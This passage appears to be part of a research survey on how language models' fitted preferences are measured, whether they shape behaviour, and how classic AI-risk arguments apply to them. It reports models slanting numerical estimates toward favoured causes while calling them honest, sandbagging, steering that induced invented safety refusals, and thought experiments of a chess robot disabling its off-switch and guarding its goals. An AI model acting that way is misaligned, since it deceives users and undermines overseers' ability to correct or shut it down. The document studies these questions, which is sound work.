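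A large exchange rate can come from a weak preference. If both curves have a slope of 0.2 and their intercepts differ by 0.46, the exchange rate is 10 to 1. But with unit variances and equal numbers of lives, the formula predicts that the model will choose the favored country only 63% of the time. Because utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, it takes many more lives to make up even a small gap. If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake.

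### What averaging over option order hides

GPT-4o sometimes chose by position. When offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders gives a 50% choice rate for each option, and the utility model then predicts held-out comparisons better.

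GPT-4o would give the same answers if it slightly preferred the car to $3,000 but favored the letter A more strongly. The average is also the same for a model that picks at random and one whose answer depends entirely on the order. This matters in practice because a user normally asks a question in only one order. The fitted utilities describe an average over two prompts and may not match the model's choices on either one.

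The researchers also varied the language, spelling, wording and option labels, and placed the questions after long passages of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across these versions. But such correlations mostly reflect large differences in utility, so they can stay high even if many choices between outcomes with similar utilities change.

### Logits as a random utility

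Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, start from the way a language model produces a token. The network gives each possible token i a score ui, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(ui/τ) / Σ exp(uj/τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. With two possible answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with ui/τ in place of the reward.

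Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is a random utility model, like Thurstone's but with a different kind of noise. Suppose we add a random term τεi to each logit, with each εi drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, and pick the token with the highest total. This token has the smallest value of exp(−εi) divided by exp(ui/τ). The quantity exp(−εi) behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random at an average rate of 1. Dividing it by exp(ui/τ) changes the rate to exp(ui/τ). The probability that a particular alarm goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

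Economists who use this model to study shoppers have to estimate the utilities from what the shoppers buy. With an open-weight language model that answers in one token, they can read the logits directly.

The identity holds for every softmax model, including one with random weights or one that always favors the letter A. It is therefore not evidence of stable preferences, and neither is the reward that the DPO formula assigns to any policy. The logits are scores for the letters A and B in one particular prompt. They measure preferences among the options only if the same option gets a consistent score when its label, position or competitors change.

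### Six tests on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function, using seven open-weight and five proprietary models, all answering without reasoning. Each prompt described two or three investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk.

| Test | What passing requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the labels offered | 0.758–1.000 |
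| Monotonicity | It favors a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Its preference passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Its choices between pairs do not form a cycle | 0.857–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | It is equally likely to pick either of two identical portfolios | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse portfolio does not change the odds between the original two | 0.122–0.920 |

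The models did well when the portfolios' returns and risks determined the answer, but badly when they had to ignore something irrelevant. GPT-4o's reflexivity score of 0.009 means it gave the same label more than 99% of the time when the portfolios were identical. This is harmless in itself because either answer leads to the same portfolio. But position also affected choices between different portfolios. In the open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk and 42% of choices between portfolios with equal fitted utility.

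The scores for monotonicity, continuity and transitivity do not show this label effect because Buchanan and Foster removed it first. Suppose a model's logits favor one portfolio by 1 and the label A by 3. The model will pick that portfolio 98% of the time when it is labeled A and 12% of the time when it is labeled B. Averaging the two rates gives 55%, which understates the preference. Buchanan and Foster instead take half the difference between A's logit leads over B in the two cases, (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which recovers the preference exactly if the label's effect is constant. The corrected score measures the preference better, but the answers users receive still include the label's effect.

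Independence of irrelevant alternatives differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries. Within one prompt, the softmax makes the odds between A and B depend only on their own logits. But adding a third portfolio changes the prompt, which may change all the logits. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds, enough to raise the probability of choosing an option from 50% to 94%. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 corresponds to a change of less than 20%.

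### Measured attitudes to risk

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster gave a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A positive β means that the model is averse to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011. Models at the two ends of this range should choose differently between, for example, a portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15% and one with a return of 15% and a standard deviation of 40%. The riskier portfolio has the higher utility if β is below 0.0046, so Qwen 3 8B, with a β of 0.0031, should take it, and Ministral 3, with a β of 0.0114, should take the safer one.

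Some of these attitudes depended on the wording of the prompt. When Buchanan and Foster rephrased it without changing the portfolios, Ministral's β fell to 0.0043, which would reverse its choice in this example. Llama 3.1 8B became almost risk-neutral under one of the new wordings. The estimation method probably didn't cause these shifts, since it accurately recovered the β that the researchers had trained into two versions of Llama.

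Written reasoning did not remove the effect of position either. In a small test, Buchanan and Foster asked four open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The preference for one position became stronger in all four, and in one model it switched to the other position.

### Seven-step ladders

Someone who prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version A+ to A, should also prefer A+ to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned this into a test. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, varying one property that makes the outcome desirable. They reviewed these seven-step ladders, checked their order with another language model, and kept 100.

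They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking each question ten times in each order. At each higher step of a ladder, the model should choose the ladder's statement over the fixed one at least as often as it did at the step below. If the share drops at any step, the seven-step curve fails. Each model produces 3,000 curves, one for each combination of ladder and fixed statement. For the six models tested with and without reasoning, the table gives the percentage of curves that passed and the percentage in which a statistical test found a reliable upward trend.

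| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, with reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

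The failures do not seem to come from confusion about the ladders. When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the higher one 99% of the time. Yet improving a ladder's statement often made the model less likely to choose it over a fixed statement.

The test is strict because one drop in six transitions is enough to fail. If the transitions were independent, GPT-5.4's pass rate of 41.3% would mean each one held about 86% of the time, and 58.6% would mean about 91%. The choices also contained a real signal. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple model to part of the data and used it to predict the rest. It gave a higher probability to a choice for the ladder's statement than to a choice against it 92% of the time, compared with 66% when they shuffled the steps.

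A model can also pass without responding to the ladder. If it always prefers the fixed statement, or always answers "A", its curve is flat and never drops. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6's average curves were unusually flat, so its high pass rate is weaker evidence of coherence than it looks. Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models but lowered the share of curves with an upward trend in all six, so some of the apparent gain may come from flatter curves. A flat curve can be reasonable, for instance if the fixed statement is much better than every step, but it doesn't show whether the model can keep the steps in order.

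Results also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the models passed 68% of the time on outcomes about life and species, compared with 38% on personal freedom. Reasoning raised the average pass rate to 89% for life and species, but only to 39% for personal freedom. Random errors should have affected all subjects more evenly. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which are deeper on some subjects than on others.

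### Does coherence grow with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues concluded in 2025 that coherence emerges as models grow, but Ajayi and colleagues found no steady gain with size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than both the smaller Nano and the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

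The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Mazeika and colleagues' models ranged from half a billion to at least 405 billion parameters, and most of their outcomes were far apart. Small language models often fail to rank even these consistently, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The ladders require a model to keep close alternatives in order, and all the GPT-5.4 models could already identify the order when asked directly. Size is also a poor guide to capability in recent models, since developers often train small models to imitate large ones. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that this training itself makes the small models more coherent.

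Buchanan and Foster's results show a similar split. In both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, the larger of the two versions they tested was more transitive but did worse on the tests for reflexivity and irrelevant alternatives. Part of the decline may come from the scoring, which depends on the size of the shift in logits, because the larger versions' logits respond more strongly to any given difference between portfolios. The evidence supports the 2025 claim for broad rankings of very different outcomes, but it gives little reason to expect that still larger models will ignore irrelevant details or order close alternatives correctly.

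### Separating preferences from mistakes

An odd choice may reflect an unusual preference or a mistake. Mistakes are less likely in simple allocation games, which require little planning. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports that Cook and colleagues used such games to estimate how averse language models are to inequality. Typically, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. Suppose the divider's utility is her own share minus λ times the amount by which it exceeds the other player's. She should keep everything if λ is below 0.5 and split the sum evenly if λ is above 0.5. One decision shows only whether her λ is above or below 0.5, so researchers need games with different payoffs to narrow the range. Cook and colleagues also used models' choices in simulated job searches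 to estimate how they discount the future.

Planning matters more in repeated games. Suppose a player can give up 2 points now to gain 3 in the next round. If she cares only about her own total, she should do so. If she discounts the next round by half, she should refuse, because the 3 points are then worth only 1.5 to her. She will also refuse if she never looks beyond the current round, and in that case an observer who assumed she planned perfectly would misjudge what she wants.

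Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences and mistakes together. They had language models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the good of the group or the environment. Their utility function includes the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and environmental outcomes. Other parameters describe how much the model discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead, how reliably it picks the best option, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it acts at random.

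This joint model predicted held-out choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning, and fitting it to one game helped somewhat in predicting choices in the others. Preferences measured with standard economic tests did not consistently predict play in the games. Armstrong and Mindermann's result that choices alone cannot separate preferences from errors still applies to the joint model. The model separates them by assuming a particular list of possible errors, so an error missing from the list could still be counted as a preference.

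### What a good fit establishes

A good fit to held-out choices shows that a language model has an informative as-if utility over the outcomes tested. Mazeika and colleagues' fit is informative because it summarizes 124,750 possible comparisons with about 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, and because its predictions about new choices could have been wrong.

The fit is better evidence for how a model ranks clearly different outcomes than for the size of the gaps between them, and exchange rates depend on those gaps. GPT-4o, which had the rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life, is also one of the models whose odds of choosing one portfolio over another shifted considerably when Buchanan and Foster added a worse portfolio to the options. That result concerns investments rather than lives, but it is a reason to treat the exact rate with caution until someone repeats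 the measurement with other sets of options.

A fitted utility also depends on the instructions the model is given. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The correlation was 0.98 between the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but 0.13 between those for Sanders and Donald Trump. The weights were the same each time, so the fit cannot show that a network has the same preferences in every role.

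A good fit doesn't support the procedural reading either. A model might compare the two outcomes by how good they are, or it might have learned from its training text which one people usually rank higher. Either process could produce the same answers, just as the two van programs produced the same routes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense", partly because they also found signs of the fitted utilities inside the models. The choices alone support only the weaker claim that the models' answers to such questions are orderly enough to predict.

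## Do the fitted preferences drive what the model does?

A utility function that predicts a language model's answers about its preferences may have no bearing on anything else the model does. Mazeika and colleagues went beyond forced choices by asking open-ended questions, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But a model that names an option may not act on it, just as someone may sincerely say that she would save the rainforest before the opera house and yet work no harder for one than for the other.

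### Preferred outcomes as a reward for good writing

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when the work would bring about an outcome they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, by the same forced-choice method. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved in groups defined by religion, nationality or animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, the rankings were mostly intuitive, with saving more lives above saving fewer, but they placed atheists and Muslims well above Christians. Such a bias would do harm if it affected the models' work.

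Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations from Chinese and reports on technical incidents, all as entries in a supposed competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without seeing the outcomes.

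The table shows the results of this test and of four comparisons that help interpret it. A win rate of 50% means no difference in quality, and the rates exclude ties.

| First entry | Second entry | First entry's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added request for effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
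| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

Adding a request for effort to a prompt that promised funding for a children's hospital improved the writing, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. Preferred outcomes produced no better work than the hospital prompt without the request, even though the models had room to improve. Telling a model that it was a world-class writer also helped, but less.

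The sponsor's promise does affect the models' work when the promised outcome is harmful. Entries were worse even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals, and the essays were about 15 words shorter. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, rather than taking them from each model's fitted ranking. The drop in quality may therefore come from a trained aversion to helping with harm.

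### What the null result rules out

The pooled interval allows only a small effect, with a win rate of at most about 54%. The results for single models are less conclusive. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but 54% of the comparisons were ties, leaving an average of 138 decided comparisons per combination. With the correction for 28 tests, the preferred outcome would have had to win about 64% of these for the effect to count as reliable. A single model could therefore have a modest tendency to work harder for what it prefers without this test detecting it.

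The win rate did not rise steadily with the difference in utility between outcomes, and the overall trend was indistinguishable from zero, although the rate was highest, at 57.3%, for the tenth of comparisons with the largest differences. This counts against the possibility that the outcomes were too close in value to matter, since the win rate should then have risen with the difference. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either. In further checks on coding problems, models solved 57.7% with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a less preferred one and 57.3% with none.

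Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences are not desires that motivate models as similar preferences would motivate an animal. Their evidence supports this for effort on tasks like these, but it doesn't show that the models have no preferences that affect their behavior. Developers train models to do each task well whoever benefits. Similarly, a translator with firm political views may translate both parties' speeches with equal care but still choose which party to work for. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models because of the cost.

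### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose which of two tasks to do. A model named its choice on the first line of its response and then had to do that task. The choice therefore had consequences, unlike a hypothetical choice between a kayak and a fall in global poverty.

One experiment offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as putting 20 or 40 words in alphabetical order. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models tended to choose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, such as sorting and converting temperatures, than for the creative ones, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. A general preference for short answers can't explain the difference, because it would apply to both kinds of task.

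In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues estimate this effect at −310 points on the Elo scale, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Nearly every model also preferred "leisure questions," which Wang and colleagues constructed from texts that models write when free to write anything. People wrote all the other questions in the main set. The models also favored well-written questions in general, so style may account for part of this preference.

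A third experiment used professional tasks from 44 occupations. Models favored scientific and technical work over real estate and retail. Wang and colleagues cut off each response after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

These results show that preferences over tasks can determine what a model does next, at least when someone offers it a choice. They are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's null result, since Wang and colleagues did not measure whether models performed better on the tasks they preferred. It is also uncertain which features of a task the models responded to, because the language models that labeled the questions often disagreed.

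### Advice, refusals and slanted answers

Models seldom choose their tasks in ordinary use, but they often advise people who are making choices. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five models' preferences among 72 entities a user might donate to, and asked the models in separate conversations for advice on where to donate. They compared the two resulting rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

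The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98 when the models advised users on which of two entities to support, and between 0.80 and 0.91 when they divided $100,000 among 36 entities. This is strong agreement, but asking which entity a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, and Slama and colleagues acknowledge that this may have invited the models to use their own preferences.

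Refusals are a less direct expression of preference. All five models refused to give advice more often when they ranked the entities low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Preference need not be the cause, because a controversial entity might both rank low and trigger a refusal.

Slama and colleagues also had the models answer reading questions for a user who would donate the winnings to a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences had no detectable effect. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, motivated the work, but Slama and colleagues point out that they did not measure it directly.

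*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found subtler effects. In one test, a user asks how many spots all living giraffes have and says they will donate to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side led to the good cause. In one example, the good cause would get the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

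In most of these tests, Betley and colleagues inferred the models' values from the same answers that the values were supposed to explain. They avoided this problem in a test on leisure activities. They asked models which activities they preferred, then told them in separate conversations to pick one of two activities at random for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activity they preferred, so their preferences affected a choice that was supposed to be random.

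In most of the positive results, the model's output directly selects what it prefers, as when it recommends a charity, picks an activity or gives a number on the right side of a threshold. In the writing contest, by contrast, it could serve its preference only by writing better. But in an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. Preferences may therefore affect effort in some settings, even though Zhou and Ackerman found no such effect.

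### Medical decisions with different costs

Many decisions involve weighing one kind of error against another. Suppose a model can diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer to a doctor, and the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.6 for deferral. If the probability of illness is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing it and 5p for ruling it out. The model should rule the illness out if p is below 12%, diagnose it if p is above 40%, and defer in between.

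In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 on four kinds of diagnosis. They asked each model for the probability of illness and, separately, for a decision, then calculated which costs best explained the decisions. These costs, combined with the stated probabilities, matched 61–82% of each model's decisions. The models' stated costs matched only 24–60%.

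Inferred costs are thus a better guide to a model's decisions than its own description. But in some settings the models deferred almost every time, and any cost function that gave deferral a low enough cost would match those decisions. Adding the model's own probability estimate to the prompt raised the match to 85–100%, but it also changed the inferred costs: the cost of deferral rose relative to the cost of errors. In a planner, information about the probability of illness would not change the cost table.

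Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. GPT-5's decisions moved in the wrong direction in 25% of cases with minimal reasoning and 12.5% with high reasoning. The improvement predicted from the requested costs correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when Yamin and colleagues instead used costs inferred from the models' decisions after the instruction, but these were the same decisions whose results they were predicting. A written cost function therefore influences these models but does not reliably replace the trade-offs they already make.

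In the games of Abels and colleagues, language models also showed less concern for their partners' payoffs and the environment than standard preference tests had suggested.

### A preference direction inside the network

None of these experiments shows how a model reaches its choices. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, could predict the fitted utilities. But the probe's success doesn't show that the network uses this information.

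In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that fitted preferences drive what a model does. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including math problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests, and fitted utilities to the models' choices. They then trained probes to predict these utilities from each network's internal numbers. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of those numbers, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. A task scores higher the further its numbers lie in that direction.

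On tasks not used in training, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when Gilg and colleagues tested the probe on a topic left out of training entirely. A probe trained on a separate network's representation of the task's text did worse, which suggests that the predictions did not come only from the task's description. The utilities also seem fairly stable. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a forum post on the same kind of probe, reports a correlation of 0.94 between utilities fitted to repeated measurements.

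If the probe tracks the model's preferences, its scores should also change when those preferences do. Adding a line such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt changed both the model's choices and the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and the two changes correlated at about 0.95. In a more demanding test, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt describing an evil character. They placed responses to 500 harmful requests and to harmless versions of them in the conversation, and read the probe at the end of each response. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones under the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher under the evil character. The text-based probe still scored harmful tasks lower, so the reversal probably reflects more than the wording of the conversation. In the same test, the gap between Qwen's scores narrowed but did not reverse.

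To find out whether the preference vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's internal numbers for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, a method called steering. At the strongest setting they report, the change was 6% of the average size of the internal numbers. The probability of choosing a given task was about 0.01 when they steered against it and 0.99 when they steered toward it. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

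This satisfies both parts of the definition of a represented evaluation, since it tracks Gemma's preferences among tasks and changing it changes the choice. For Qwen, the evidence covers only the first part. Its probe predicted preferences better than Gemma's did, but steering had no comparable effect. Qwen sends each token through only some parts of the network, which may have interfered with steering, or it may compute its choices from something else that correlates with the probe's direction.

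It is unclear what Gemma's direction represents. The same probe scores true statements higher than false ones, which suggests that the direction represents something broader than liking a task, perhaps general approval. Steering can also affect more than pairwise choices. It raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma carried out from 0% to 65%, and steering the other way made Gemma invent safety concerns to refuse some harmless requests. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out every explanation based on how strongly a task stands out in the prompt. They also found several independent directions that predict preferences, so this one is not the only place where the network stores its utilities.

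The direction tracks which task Gemma prefers, whereas Zhou and Ackerman's utilities ranked outcomes in the world. A network could represent its preferences between tasks and use them to choose its work without representing how good it would be if a sponsor saved a thousand lives. Someone could test this by training a probe on the outcomes from the writing contest, steering along the probe's direction while the model writes, and checking whether the quality of the entries changes.

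### Does the evaluation belong to the model or the persona?

Developers train a chat model to respond as a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can make it respond as another character, or persona. Mazeika and colleagues found that one model's fitted utilities varied widely depending on which politician it was told to imitate. Each persona might have its own mechanism for evaluating options, or all personas might share one mechanism that gives different results for each.

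Gilg and colleagues tested this by applying the probe trained on the default assistant to other personas. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so if the probe had only learned the assistant's preferences, its scores should have had a similar correlation with the evil persona's utilities. Instead, the correlation was +0.24, though this is still weak. For every pair of the seven personas studied, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than the similarity between their preferences would suggest.

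Steering gave a clearer result. Under six persona prompts, the assistant's preference vector moved the average probability of choosing a task from about 0.05 to 0.95. When Gilg and colleagues applied the vector to a harmless task, even the evil persona chose that task over a harmful one, which suggests that the vector doesn't just make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

Personas do not always share the same representations. When Qwen was trained, rather than prompted, to play a sadistic character, probes did not transfer between that character and the default assistant in either direction. A smaller Llama model showed some transfer to characters created by training. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller networks may have to reuse the same representations, while larger ones have room to keep personas separate.

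Personas also don't override everything else about a model. Palmer et al. (2025) found that persona prompts had less effect on how language models divided money than directly adjusting the models' internal numbers.

In Gemma, then, the machinery for evaluating tasks belongs at least partly to the network, but the preferences it produces depend on the persona. If one underlying agent were playing all the characters, some preferences might persist across them. Gilg and colleagues looked for such a common set of preferences and found no clear evidence of one.

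## Which arguments for AI risk need an explicit utility function?

Researchers wrote many of the best-known arguments for AI risk in terms of expected utility, before large language models existed. A language model usually stores no utility function, and its preferences can change with the persona it plays. Most of the arguments still apply to language models, because they need a weaker premise than their wording suggests. Their shared reasoning is that, unless something prevents it, a system that pursues some result will tend to stay in operation, keep its goal and gain resources, because doing so would help bring that result about. The arguments differ in what counts as pursuing a result.

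### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. His standard example, developed in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. With one unstated premise added, the third, his argument for self-protection is:

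1. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
2. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games.
3. The robot's model of the world includes the plug and the people who might pull it.
4. Nothing in the utility function counts against stopping them.

A robot that maximizes the number of chess games it expects to win will prevent people from unplugging it if it expects to win more games by doing so. Suppose it expects to win 100 more games if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that someone will unplug it before it wins any. Disabling the switch would take as long as winning 5 games. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 80 games and disabling it is worth 95. If the designers subtracted 20 from the robot's utility for disabling the switch, that option would be worth only 75, and the robot should leave the switch alone. By similar reasoning, the robot should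 acquire money and computing power. It should also block an engineer who wants it to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal is meaningless outside the search space its designers defined it for. This is correct for AlphaZero, because its scoring rule covers finished games and no sequence of legal moves leads to a position in which someone has unplugged the computer. So AlphaZero has an explicit utility but no reason to protect itself. But the objection applies only to the third premise, and a robot that has to find its way around a room may well have a model that includes the plug.

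The first premise is stronger than the argument needs. Omohundro (2016) condenses the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A system with the goal of playing good chess should avoid being turned off, because it would play no chess once it was off. This version does not mention utilities or probabilities. A robot that could only rank plans by whether they led to more or less chess would reach the same conclusion, at least when protecting itself had no downside.

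In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro also applied his argument to neural networks and every other design, and accepted that developers might at first bury a system's goals in an algorithm. He expected advanced systems to acquire an explicit utility function, but thought they could have drives before then. He argued that a system with circular preferences wastes resources, so if it can inspect itself, it has reason to remove the circularity before anyone exploits it. This pushes it toward behaving as if it had a utility function. If it also expects later versions of itself to rewrite their own code, it has reason to state its present goals clearly so that the rewriting will serve them.

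His case for the last step is less convincing. A system whose goals are spread across a network's weights can preserve them by copying the weights, without writing the goals down. Writing the goals down might change them if the system misjudged what they were. Language models made a similar mistake when Yamin and colleagues asked them to state the costs behind their medical decisions.

### Bostrom on final goals

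Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) states the central idea in terms of final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Together, the theses suggest that a very capable agent could have a goal nobody wanted and still seek resources and survival in predictable ways.

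Bostrom assumes little about the agent's internal design. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows for systems with nothing resembling human beliefs and desires, as long as someone could build them to pursue any given goal. But he suggests that an agent's motivations may have to be integrated with its decision process. A utility function that merely fits the agent's past behavior would not meet this condition.

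The argument for self-preservation also requires a goal that extends into the future. A system that cares only about its current answer has little reason to keep running after it gives that answer. Preserving a goal requires more foresight. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has reason to prevent the goal from being changed. Bostrom considers goal preservation more basic than survival for software, because a program can let one copy of itself be deleted if another copy will pursue the same goal.

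The argument that an agent will try to prevent changes to its goal works only if the agent foresees that its goal may change and judges the consequences by the goal it has now. KataGo does neither. Its utility function changes during a game as the predicted score changes, but its search does not represent these changes, so the program never acts to prevent them.

### Agents that edit their own objective

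Tom Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument for goal preservation in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), and found that the argument depends on how an agent evaluates the future. Suppose a chess agent expects to win 10 games, each worth 1. It can replace its utility function with one that gives 100 whatever happens, after which it would stop playing. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value keeping and replacing the function as follows.

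| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the old function | Install the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 10 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, without foreseeing that the change will affect its behavior | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | By its present function, foreseeing that it will stop playing | 10 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent installs the new utility function, the ignorant agent is indifferent and might install it by accident, and the realistic agent keeps the old one. Everitt and colleagues conclude that only realistic agents can safely have the ability to modify themselves. They mean that such an agent will keep its original goal, which benefits its developers only if that goal was the right one.

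An agent can also tamper with the measurement its utility function depends on, without changing the function itself. Omohundro describes a chess robot that records its wins in an internal register. If its utility is the number in the register, the robot does best by increasing that number without playing. Changing the register would not increase its utility if that depended on the games themselves.

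These arguments do need a stored objective or score within the system's reach. Omohundro's exceptions to goal preservation need one too, as he points out. For example, an agent might delete a part of its utility function that takes up too much storage and is unlikely to matter. It might also add a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms its other goals, and show the new function to its rivals to deter them, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. A language model running without its reward model has no such function to edit. If it can alter the tests that grade its code, tampering becomes possible again, but the stored score is then in the model's environment, and the model may or may not pursue a high score.

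### From coherence to the pursuit of outcomes

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a reason to expect utility-like behavior from systems that nobody designed to have it. As critics usually reconstruct the argument, it has four steps:

1. An agent whose choices violate the axioms of expected utility will sometimes give up resources for nothing, as the fruit trader with circular preferences does.
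2. Strong optimization, whether by training or by the agent itself, tends to remove such losses.
3. A highly optimized agent will therefore look to people as if it maximizes expected utility.
4. An agent that maximizes expected utility pursues outcomes in the world, so it has the incentives that Omohundro described.

The third step uses only an as-if utility, and Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that this cannot support the fourth. Every behavior maximizes some utility function, even a robot's twitching on the floor, so we cannot predict what an agent will do from the fact that it maximizes one. We also cannot conclude from this fact that the agent is dangerous, since some behavior is harmless.

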